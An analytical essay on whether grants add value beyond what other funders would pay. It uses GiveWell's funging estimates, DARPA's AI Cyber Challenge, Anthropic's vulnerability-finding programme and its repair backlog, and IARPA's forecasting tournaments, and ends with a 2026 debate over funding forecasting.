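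What funders say about their own plans is useful but can go out of date quickly. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million to distribute mosquito nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In July the Global Fund's team for the country had said that budget cuts would probably force the Fund to drop 2026 campaigns in two provinces it had intended to cover, so the Fund seemed very unlikely to take on a new one. This was a large part of why GiveWell cut its funging adjustment from 15 percent to 5 percent (GiveWell 2026). In February 2026 the same team said that the Fund might be able to keep its original commitments. Those had never included Ituri, so the 5 percent may still have been right, but some of the evidence for it was out of date within seven months.

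Funders may also not be candid, because an agency that hopes a foundation will pay has a reason to say it can't afford to. In 2024 GiveWell gave the Center for Global Development $197,000 to ask governments, aid agencies and other donors why they weren't already funding the programmes of GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) lists among its reservations that officials might not answer honestly if they thought their answers would become public.

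Budget documents don't depend on anyone's candour, but a budget line can fall for reasons unrelated to interest in the work. The American government's request for the Global Fund dropped from $2 billion for 2024 to $1.2 billion for 2025. According to Devex's *Why the US commitment to the Global Fund has cratered*, the cause was a law that stops the United States from giving more than a third of the total, combined with disappointing contributions from other donors. Under such a cap, each extra $2 from other donors lets the United States give another $1, up to what it has pledged. A private gift could therefore allow more American funding, though a donor who saw only the cut might have concluded that the government was losing interest and that the gift would merely fill the hole. A donor considering a cyberdefense grant would likewise need to find out what rule or decision produced the budget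 figure, and whether the agency is allowed to spend the money on outside software at all.

Probably the best evidence is what happened to similar projects that a funder considered and didn't fund. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) follows five net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation discussed in 2012 and 2013 but never paid for:

| Place | What happened without the foundation |
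|---|---|
| Nigeria | A major funder filled the gap within a couple of months |
| Senegal | A delay of about six months |
| Sierra Leone | A delay of six to nine months, so that the distribution took place during an Ebola outbreak |
| Togo | A delay of at least 18 months |
| Cameroon | A delay of about three years |

All five eventually found other money, so a grantmaker who asked only whether somebody else would pay would conclude that the foundation's grants add nothing. If the grantmaker also asked how soon, they would conclude that the grants usually add a lot. The patching example therefore has a separate scenario for a company that pays a year later. The replacement money also had other uses. In Sierra Leone, some of it came from other malaria programmes.

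Five cases are few, and GiveWell didn't fully investigate whether lack of money caused each delay. Refused projects may also differ from accepted ones. If a foundation turns down a team because its code is poor, other funders will probably turn it down for the same reason, and the foundation's grants to good teams will then look more necessary than they are. The fairest comparison is with near misses, projects that a foundation almost funded but dropped for reasons unrelated to quality, such as running out of budget. GiveWell intends to make this comparison. But in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025), GiveWell gave itself 5 out of 10 for learning how its grants affect other funders and said that most of the planned work hadn't begun. If an organisation that made about $340 million of grants in 2024 has been slow to do this work, a small safety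 foundation shouldn't expect to have good numbers soon.

A foundation can also check its estimates after making a grant. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* reports that GiveWell cut its estimate of the deaths averted by a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria from 2,200 to about 450, partly because fewer children than expected lacked the vitamin and more would have received supplements anyway. It is harder to tell what a grant added when a government is already working towards the same goal. In Tanzania, a GiveWell-funded programme advised the government on treating pneumonia, and the share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48 to 90 percent. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* explains that the best clue that the advice had helped was that stocks of this drug grew faster than stocks of medicines the programme hadn't targeted. A cyberdefense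 funder could compare the software it paid to patch with similar software it didn't fund, but this would overstate the grant's effect if volunteers had moved from the unfunded software to the funded software.

A foundation can handle some of the uncertainty through the terms of the grant instead of the estimate. After the American aid cuts, GiveWell made recoverable grants, under which charities would return unspent money if the government resumed its funding before the campaigns started. Suppose the foundation in the patching example could recover all of its $5 million whenever somebody else turned out to be paying now, and could spend it on something worth 0.9 per dollar. The grant's value would rise by 25% × (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.18 per dollar. However, the clause only works if the other funder makes its decision without regard to the grant, as Congress might. A company that sees the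 foundation has already paid will keep its money, and the foundation will never learn that it could have recovered its own. If fixing the flaws can wait, the foundation would do better to announce nothing until such a company has set its budget.

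## Cyberdefense: what large programmes have paid for and what remains undone

The patching grant in the last example resembles work that the American government and several AI companies already pay for. Since 2023 they have spent a great deal on systems that look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. These systems have found tens of thousands of possible flaws, but maintainers have repaired only a small fraction of them. A donor therefore needs to know how much of the existing funding goes to finding flaws and how much to repairing them.

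### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA announced a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, joined in March 2024 to make sure the contest covered weaknesses in health care, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Seven of the 42 teams in the semifinal reached the final in August 2025.

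The competition's prizes totalled $29.5 million, according to the official website as quoted in a recap by lkmidas (2025). Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The remaining $7 million went to seven small businesses in an earlier funding track. DARPA therefore handed out about $21 million before the final began, which makes the competition closer to a programme of research grants than to a prize for a finished product.

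Companies added much less. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or about $1 million in total. The finalists had to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. This requirement probably did more for additionality than the credits, since a security company would normally sell a good tool for finding flaws.

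*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the competition, describes how the final worked. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl. Each team's system ran on its own for about 143 hours. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. A system earned one or two points for proving that a flaw was real and three to six for a repair that kept the program working, with more points for faster answers. It could earn up to seven more by correctly matching its proofs, its repairs and any outside reports of the same flaw. Wrong answers lowered the score.

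The teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. News reports give two different success rates because DARPA first said it had planted 70 flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

| | Share of 70 (first announcement) | Share of 63 (corrected) | Share of the 54 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found (54) | 77% | 86% | |
| Patched (43) | 61% | 68% | 80% |

DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all the flaws planted. Either way, the result was a big improvement on the semifinal a year earlier, when DARPA reported that teams found 37 percent of the flaws and patched 25 percent.

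The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 of the flaws patched.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. This average includes tasks where a system found or fixed nothing, although people sometimes quote it as the price of a success. It also leaves out the cost of two years of development and of the time maintainers would need to check each patch.

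### What decided the result

Reliability mattered more than clever methods. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for second-placed Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that it built most of this lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Theori, the company that came third, would have come second if it had submitted fewer wrong answers.

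Zhang and colleagues also tried standard tools on the same flaws. An ordinary automated tester found 34 of the 63, and two simple AI agents could each repair about half. A system that did only these basic things, but did them reliably, would have placed in the top three. Together, the finalists still found 22 flaws that the standard tester missed. Many of the paper's contributors work at Georgia Tech, so a reader might discount its praise for the winner slightly, but the paper draws on the organisers' records and also lists the winner's failures.

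Lack of money did not hold the teams back. According to Zhang and colleagues, each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the final, and five of the seven used less than a quarter of the credits.

Checking the patches was harder. In the tests of the two simple agents, one produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers judged that it had not properly repaired 20 of them. For the other agent, it was 26 of 57. Some patches stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying mistake in place, and others changed what the program did. Running the models cost $341, while the human review took two person-weeks, which at $3,000 a week would cost nearly 18 times as much.

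Those agents used a model from February 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But a maintainer still has to decide whether a patch changes something users rely on, which takes time even when the patch is correct.

General-purpose models soon caught up with much of what DARPA's finalists had built. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. This is the automation problem Forethought described, in which a funder mainly buys an ability earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. DARPA's money may still have a lasting benefit, because the finalists' systems are free to copy. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that they are far cheaper to run than the big AI companies' models. Trent Brunson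 of Trail of Bits told the publication that companies might spend $50,000 or more on Claude without realising it. He has an interest in saying so, but the difference in cost would matter to an operator with a small budget.

### The $1.4 million follow-on fund

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on real, important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the end of the programme in March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000 and kept the rest.

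The payment rules could explain the unspent money without any shortage of willing software projects. Each of the seven teams could earn at most $200,000, so the $1.4 million fund could run out only if every team reached its limit. A team needed at least 20 projects to do that, because it could earn at most $10,000 per project. If three teams had hardly taken part, about this much would have been left over. Cybersecurity Dive gives no reason for the unspent money, which on its own is little evidence of whether money or adoption was the constraint.

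The teams' dealings with critical infrastructure are better evidence. DARPA introduced them to operators and equipment suppliers, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher there, said that some organisations didn't understand how the systems would fit their networks, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission. He called this red tape the biggest limitation so far. A grant could pay someone to spend six months inside a water utility, getting approvals and testing patches on old equipment. That might remove the red tape, which a larger prize fund wouldn't have done, but the work is slow and would produce few impressive numbers.

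Another obstacle, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that the finalists built their systems for clusters of cloud computers and could spend hundreds of dollars on a single task, while a volunteer maintainer needs a cheap system that runs on one machine. Adapting the systems is unglamorous engineering that a donor could pay for.

### What AI companies pay for

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to powerful models for defensive work, is the largest company programme with a published budget. It launched in April 2026 with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. In June it added about 150 organisations and reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first partners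 had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October Anthropic had merged the project into a wider scheme with three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

The $104 million is about three and a half times DARPA's prize total, but this comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's contribution. Up to $100 million of it is in credits for Anthropic's own product, which presumably cost the company less than their face value and can't be used to pay maintainers. Of the $4 million in cash, $2.5 million went to two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. For every dollar that could pay someone to deal with reports, Anthropic therefore offered up to $25 of computing that could produce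 more of them.

The credits can also pay for drafting fixes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) commits the company to including a patch or workaround with each report where possible. Eligible maintainers can also apply for six free months of the company's top subscription.

OpenAI began with a $1 million cybersecurity grant programme in 2023 and committed $10 million in model credits to cyberdefense in February 2026. It has also built an agent that scans code for flaws. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free automated testing service for open-source projects, since 2016, and DARPA's organisers used it as the basis for their competition's final. Google's newer tools include Big Sleep, which searches for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes repairs. CodeMender had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects when Google DeepMind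 introduced it in October 2025.

A donor who funded another AI tool for finding flaws in popular open-source software would therefore be competing with three of the world's best-funded AI companies, all of which do some of this work for free.

### The repair gap

Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026 from Anthropic (2026):

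| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. Still, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of what Anthropic had reported to them.

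VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, who found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, far fewer than Anthropic's figure of 629. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says a further 4,866 were with maintainers, which would make the repair rate about 4 percent. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts of fixed flaws and concluded that the 217 are a subset of the 629. Anthropic's figure includes any flaw for which maintainers released a fix after the report, even if they never replied, and is the better number for judging whether software has become safer. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertises its products at the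 end of the review.

Some of the gap is only delay, since many of the reports are recent and a good repair takes time. An earlier count helps separate delay from a real shortage of capacity. In May 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the first figures, which were 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
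|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

Maintainers doubled the share of reports patched, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. The true increase in reports may be larger, because Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

As long as reports arrive seven times as fast as patches, paying for more reports will produce few extra repairs. Suppose the maintainers of one library receive 70 reports a month and can fix 10 flaws. If a donor pays for better scanning and the reports double to 140, the maintainers still fix 10. The extra reports help only if they reveal a more dangerous flaw, which the maintainers then fix first. The donor could instead pay for enough help to fix 12 flaws a month.

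More reports could even leave users worse off. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days rather than 90 before publishing serious flaws, and 45 days before publishing others. It made the change because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so withholding them for months no longer protects anyone. This is reasonable, and Anthropic will allow more time for software that is hard to update, but maintainers who were already behind will have less time to catch up.

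Not every report in the backlog is a real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that had been assessed or were awaiting assessment, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck. He had therefore rejected about three quarters of the reports he had decided on, while the outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and curl is one carefully tested program. Still, somebody had to spend hours establishing that those 19 reports were wrong. KIberblick notes that since late October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because there were too many to handle privately.

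KIberblick's small flaw-finding project had more hopeful results. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, after checking each one and preparing evidence that a maintainer could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference from Anthropic's results, since KIberblick averaged eight and Anthropic about seven and a half. Careful checking might explain it, but KIberblick is describing its own work and may have chosen projects with unusually responsive maintainers.

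All these counts exclude proprietary software. When Microsoft or Cisco uses Anthropic's model to find a flaw in its own product, its engineers can repair it without telling anybody. The repair gap is therefore known to exist only where an organization reports flaws to people outside it.

### Cuts to public services

Small organisations rely more than large ones on free government help. Some of the planned cuts at CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, would reduce that help. In September 2025 CISA had already stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gave free warnings and security services to local governments and many public hospitals and utilities. The centre now charges for membership, and although a large city can afford the fee, a village water board may leave.

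Another scare involved the CVE catalogue, which gives every publicly known software flaw a number so that defenders know they are discussing the same one. In April 2025, MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue for the American government, warned that its contract was about to expire. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the catalogue's board announced a new foundation to protect it, and the European Union opened its own database a few weeks later.

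The catalogue survived, and VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in 2026 by early November. For a donor, the episode supports both sides of the neglectedness argument. A service that nearly every security team uses had depended on one contract with one agency, a weakness that doesn't show up in large spending totals. But the government paid within about a day of the public warning, so an emergency grant from a foundation to replace that money might have added very little. An earlier grant to plan how the catalogue could have several funders would probably have been more useful.

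### Replacing old code instead of repairing it

Developers who repair flaws one at a time may never catch up with AI systems that find them by the thousand. They could instead remove whole classes of flaw. Much of the world's older software is written in C, a programming language that lets a program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory by mistake. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 percent of the flaws it fixed each year were mistakes in handling memory. Rust, a newer language, rules out most of these mistakes before the program runs.

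DARPA started the TRACTOR programme ("Translating All C to Rust") in 2024 to automate the conversion. It pays researchers to develop tools whose output is as good as a skilled Rust programmer's.

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a more practical project called "The Great Refactor". A new organisation would use AI to convert widely used open-source libraries, aiming for 100 million lines by 2030 on a budget of about $100 million, or about a dollar a line. At that price, converting curl, which had about 240,000 lines of C in Zhang and colleagues' count, would cost about $240,000, and converting the network analyser Wireshark, which had 4.9 million, would cost about $4.9 million.

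DARPA's programme weakens the case for a donor to fund translation tools. So does the rapid improvement of commercial coding models, which has probably made a dollar a line too high a figure for the translation itself. But neither covers the work of choosing the most important libraries, testing the new versions and persuading users to switch. If the Great Refactor went ahead with TRACTOR's tools, most of its additional value would come from that work.

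It would also run into the same shortage of maintainers. A volunteer who has looked after a C library for 20 years may not know Rust, and might reasonably refuse to take responsibility for 200,000 lines of model-written code. If the old version stays in use, the project has created a second library to maintain and made hardly anyone safer. To find out how often this happens, a donor could fund a small pilot that converts three or four libraries whose maintainers want the change, then count how many users have switched a year later. The plan could do some good with less than the full $100 million because each new library that people adopt is valuable by itself, unlike an automatic repair tool that is useless until it is nearly perfect.

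### Where the money is crowded and where it is thin

The search for flaws in popular open-source software looks crowded. DARPA, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all paid for it, and different searchers are starting to find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic itself sees more rediscovery as models improve. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it matches another of its own, so the jump in duplicates in its ledger, from two to 1,670 in two months, shows only that its models keep finding the same flaws. Garrity's later review probably misreads the jump as a sign that others are finding the flaws first.

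Searches are still turning up software flaws, which is evidence that this work isn't crowded. Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws between September and November, and the company's reports cover just 680 projects. Some kinds of software have also received much less attention. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to examine medical devices because manufacturers usually supply their software only as machine code, which is harder for AI models to analyse. A grant to search neglected medical equipment for flaws could add a good deal, provided that the manufacturer has agreed to fix them.

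The market for intrusion detection also looks crowded, at least for customers with money, since a bank or a large hospital can choose among many products. It may serve small clinics less well, mainly because vendors design for buyers with security staff, which many of these clinics lack.

Maintainers seem to be short of time. Anthropic acknowledges on the page for *OSS Scanner*, its free scanning service, that reports already overwhelm many projects, and it recommends the service only to those that can keep up. Some maintainers asked the company earlier in the year to slow down. Anthropic is also behind on reviewing. By October it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000.

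But the shortage may be cheap enough for somebody else to fix. Suppose an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year and can check and repair three flaws a week, or about 150 a year. Clearing all 4,458 unpatched reports would take 30 engineers one year and cost about $6 million. A safety foundation could afford that, but so could Anthropic, which has promised up to 16 times as much in credits and whose reputation suffers when the backlog grows. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays some maintainers with public money. A donor should therefore ask the AI companies what they plan to spend before paying for the repairs. The estimate assumes that the engineers exist and that maintainers will trust them, but a newcomer can't immediately be trusted to approve changes to a widely used library. And if models learn to check patches as well as they now find flaws, part of the shortage could disappear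 within a year or two.

Small hospitals and utilities also seem to get little support. The public services they use are shrinking, and few have adopted DARPA's tools. But there is more money for helping them than the cuts suggest. In 2024 ARPA-H announced a programme of more than $50 million to automate the patching of hospital equipment. Trail of Bits is working with the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices, in a project that Cybersecurity Dive describes as the biggest success so far. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic recruited 11 firms in October 2026 to bring its models to the defenders of industrial systems. Small operators also benefit, without doing anything, when someone fixes an open-source library in their equipment and the manufacturer passes the fix on.

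Most of these programmes supply technology, but most of the operators who turned Theori down weren't short of it. A grant for small utilities is more likely to add something if it pays for people who install updates, test them on old machines and stay long enough to deal with the ones that fail. The donor would have to accept a high cost per site. It would also need to choose sites where a failure would hurt many people, because protecting a few hundred clinics one by one does little to prevent a catastrophe.

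## Forecasting: what public, philanthropic and commercial money has bought

Forecasting went through much the same sequence as automatic patching, about ten years earlier. The American government paid for a better forecasting method, which worked, but intelligence analysts hardly used it. Donors then spent tens of millions of dollars on forecasting, and in 2026 some of the people most closely involved in that funding argued over whether it had achieved anything.

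### IARPA's two competitions

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme in 2010. Its main activity was a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. According to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, five teams recruited thousands of people to answer about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events. Every day each team combined its members' answers and sent the resulting probabilities to an independent evaluator. The teams competed against each other and against the simple average of a comparison group's forecasts.

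The evaluator used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecaster who gives a coup an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. IARPA had asked for a 50 percent improvement on the comparison group, and the project achieved about 70 percent, more than the other four teams' combined improvement. An hour of online training made its forecasters about 10 percent more accurate. The project also put people in teams and gave more weight to forecasts from those with good records, whom it called superforecasters.

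Its algorithm then pushed some combined forecasts further from 50 percent, for example from 70 to 90. That change improves the Brier score by 0.08 (from 0.09 to 0.01) if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 (from 0.49 to 0.81) if it doesn't, so it improves the average score if such events happen more than 80 percent of the time. They may well, because several people who each know something different and each say 70 percent together have more evidence than any one of them.

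*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best algorithms gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. That figure probably overstates their skill a little, because a question counts once for every day it stays open, including the last few days, when the answer may be nearly obvious.

IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, paid teams to build systems in which people and statistical models forecast together. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Ward and Galstyan, 2024) describes one such system, built by a team led from the University of Southern California and used by 1,085 people to forecast 398 questions. Users could see a model's forecast before making their own, and the system weighted people and models by their skill. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports that the programme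 improved on the baseline for human-only systems by 10 percent. This is much smaller than the gain in ACE, but the baseline was harder to beat because it already represented the best that people could do without machines.

IARPA's public summaries give no total cost for either programme. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) describes the Southern California team's award as a four-year, multimillion-dollar grant. Good Judgment's volunteer forecasters received only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, though many spent dozens of hours a week on the questions.

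### What the agencies did with the results

IARPA also helped set up a prediction market inside the government, which ran on the agencies' classified network from 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. This market used points instead of money, and about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it.

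The market's forecasts seem to have been better than those in analysts' ordinary reports, though it is hard to compare the two fairly. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports used words instead of numbers, experienced analysts who didn't trade on the market read them and supplied probabilities. The market's forecasts were more accurate. A reply, *Too soon to tell* (2019), objected that the market had attracted people who like making numerical forecasts and are good at it. Analysts who answer an urgent request from a policymaker may also get no chance to update. Both points are fair and weaken the claim that the market was a better method, but they matter less to an agency that only wants the better forecast.

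Almost nobody used the market's forecasts, whatever their accuracy. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or ACE. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times in its entire existence, which is one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. None of the 25 knew of a finished report that used a forecast from ACE's method, although the agencies did circulate Good Judgment's training material.

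No agency became the market's permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's long-range assessments, took it over and then gave it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system wasn't a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted their interviewees' explanations into five groups:

| Obstacle to using crowd forecasts | Share of interviewees who raised it |
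|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use them | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Platforms being hard to use | 8% |
| Forecasts not showing the reasoning behind them | 8% |

These percentages come from a small group of interviewees, many of them already sympathetic to forecasting. They are also somewhat indirect, because the interviewers asked how to make new forecasting initiatives last and inferred the obstacles from the answers. Still, the table gives no reason to think the agencies needed a more accurate algorithm. Better publicity might have dealt with the third obstacle, but the first two would have remained even if every forecast had been perfect.

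Public money therefore paid for developing the method but for very little of its use, which complicates both sides of the neglectedness argument. A donor who funded research on accuracy in 2012 would have duplicated a well-run government programme. The work that went unfunded in 2020 was the routine work of running the platform and getting analysts to read it. But a foundation could hardly have taken over a market on a classified network, and an agency that wouldn't adopt its own free tool might not have adopted a donor's.

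Advocates still think better forecasts could be enormously valuable. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo urging American intelligence to take up crowd forecasting, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND and a former director of IARPA. He said that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were multi-trillion-dollar decisions, and that forecasts a percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. One percent of $2 trillion is $20 billion, but a forecast is worth that much only if the people deciding on the war read it and are willing to act on it.

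IARPA has since turned to other work. In April 2026 it announced five new AI programmes for sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs, language and online video, and described none of them as forecasting (IARPA, 2026). Three months later its parent office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, announced a 30 percent cut in staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). That figure covers the whole office, so the effect on IARPA is unclear, but this is a poor time to expect the office to adopt an unfamiliar method that it has already dropped once.

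### What donors bought

Philanthropists had begun to fill some of the gap. Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast long-range and catastrophic risks. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records two grants to it from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, worth $6.3 million over three years. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast questions about science, technology and politics, has received several million dollars. Foretell, a crowd forecasting site for questions about technology and security, began at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2020. Like the classified market, it changed hands repeatedly, but it always found a new host, first the University of Maryland, where it was called INFER, and later RAND.

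Coefficient Giving eventually had a separate Forecasting Fund, which paid for platforms, AI tools, research on methods, tournaments and attempts to get forecasts into high-stakes decisions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, a figure Coefficient hasn't confirmed in its notices about the fund. If it is right, the fund made up about 1.5 percent of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed that year.

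The fund closed soon afterwards. Coefficient Giving had invited proposals for AI systems that forecast or help people reason, and expected to give $8–10 million to the best of them. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the application deadline, an update to its *Request for Proposals* announced that the fund was winding down. Coefficient would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

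Neither notice gives a reason, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the two dates, doesn't discuss the closure. A general shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, because the letter says nearly every fund would have a bigger budget in 2026. The letter also says AI models have reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and domain experts predicted, but it doesn't connect this with the closure.

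The closure is weak evidence that forecasting grants achieve little. Coefficient may have closed the fund for that reason, but it may also have decided that its best forecasting projects belonged with its other AI projects, or lost the staff to run a separate fund. It has not stopped making the key grants, as it presumably would have if it thought the whole field was worthless. Other donors haven't abandoned the field either. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, an established source of small AI safety grants, and lists forecasting among the fields the new fund will support.

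### The 2026 argument

Shortly after the closure, in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) argued that funders should go further and stop funding forecasting, which he didn't think was useful. He wrote that he had once ranked first on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and had made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, where people bet real money, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

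By his count, effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had each raised billions of dollars from investors, and he put trading on prediction markets at about $500 billion a year. The results he saw were odds on basketball players and on the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes. Donors to other causes could point to hens freed from cages or to about 200,000 lives saved by mosquito nets. He knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. He accepted that donors might reasonably make a few long-shot bets on forecasting, but argued that this strategy also requires them to stop when the bets fail.

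His figures are rough. The $100 million is the sum of entries in Coefficient's grant records. The market figure is trading volume, which counts the same dollar every time it changes hands. If the platforms kept 1 percent of it, $500 billion of trading would bring in $5 billion, mostly from people betting on sport. That would still be far more than donors have ever spent on forecasting, but for a grantmaker's purposes the market figure overstates how much money goes into it.

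At least one entry was wrong. Abramovitch had written that the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, had received millions of dollars. A representative of the Centre replied that it hadn't, and that it earned most of its income from organisations that paid for help with their decisions. Abramovitch accepted the correction. The representative, who also mentioned work for leading AI companies and for a British minister's team, largely agreed with the rest of the complaint. He thought donors had spent too much on platforms and research, and hardly anything on putting forecasts to use.

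Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the fullest defence. He wrote that the institute had influenced AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials, but he couldn't publish the details. He did describe how one of its tournaments helped persuade Coefficient to fund better AI benchmarks, because the forecasters had predicted that AI would soon master the existing ones. He also pointed to citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and in major newspapers.

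Rosenberg leads an organisation whose budget depends on the answer, as he acknowledged at the start, and most of his strongest evidence is confidential. That doesn't make the evidence false, since advice to a security agency is usually confidential. The institute shows its funders more than it shows the public, but an outside donor has little to go on. The benchmark example is the best public one because it is tied to a specific decision, though the decision-maker was a foundation that already believed in forecasting. Citations are weaker evidence because an official can quote a forecast to support a policy chosen months earlier.

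He also acknowledged that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and said he was underwhelmed by their accuracy on it. He thought forecasting research in general was still having far less impact than he had long hoped.

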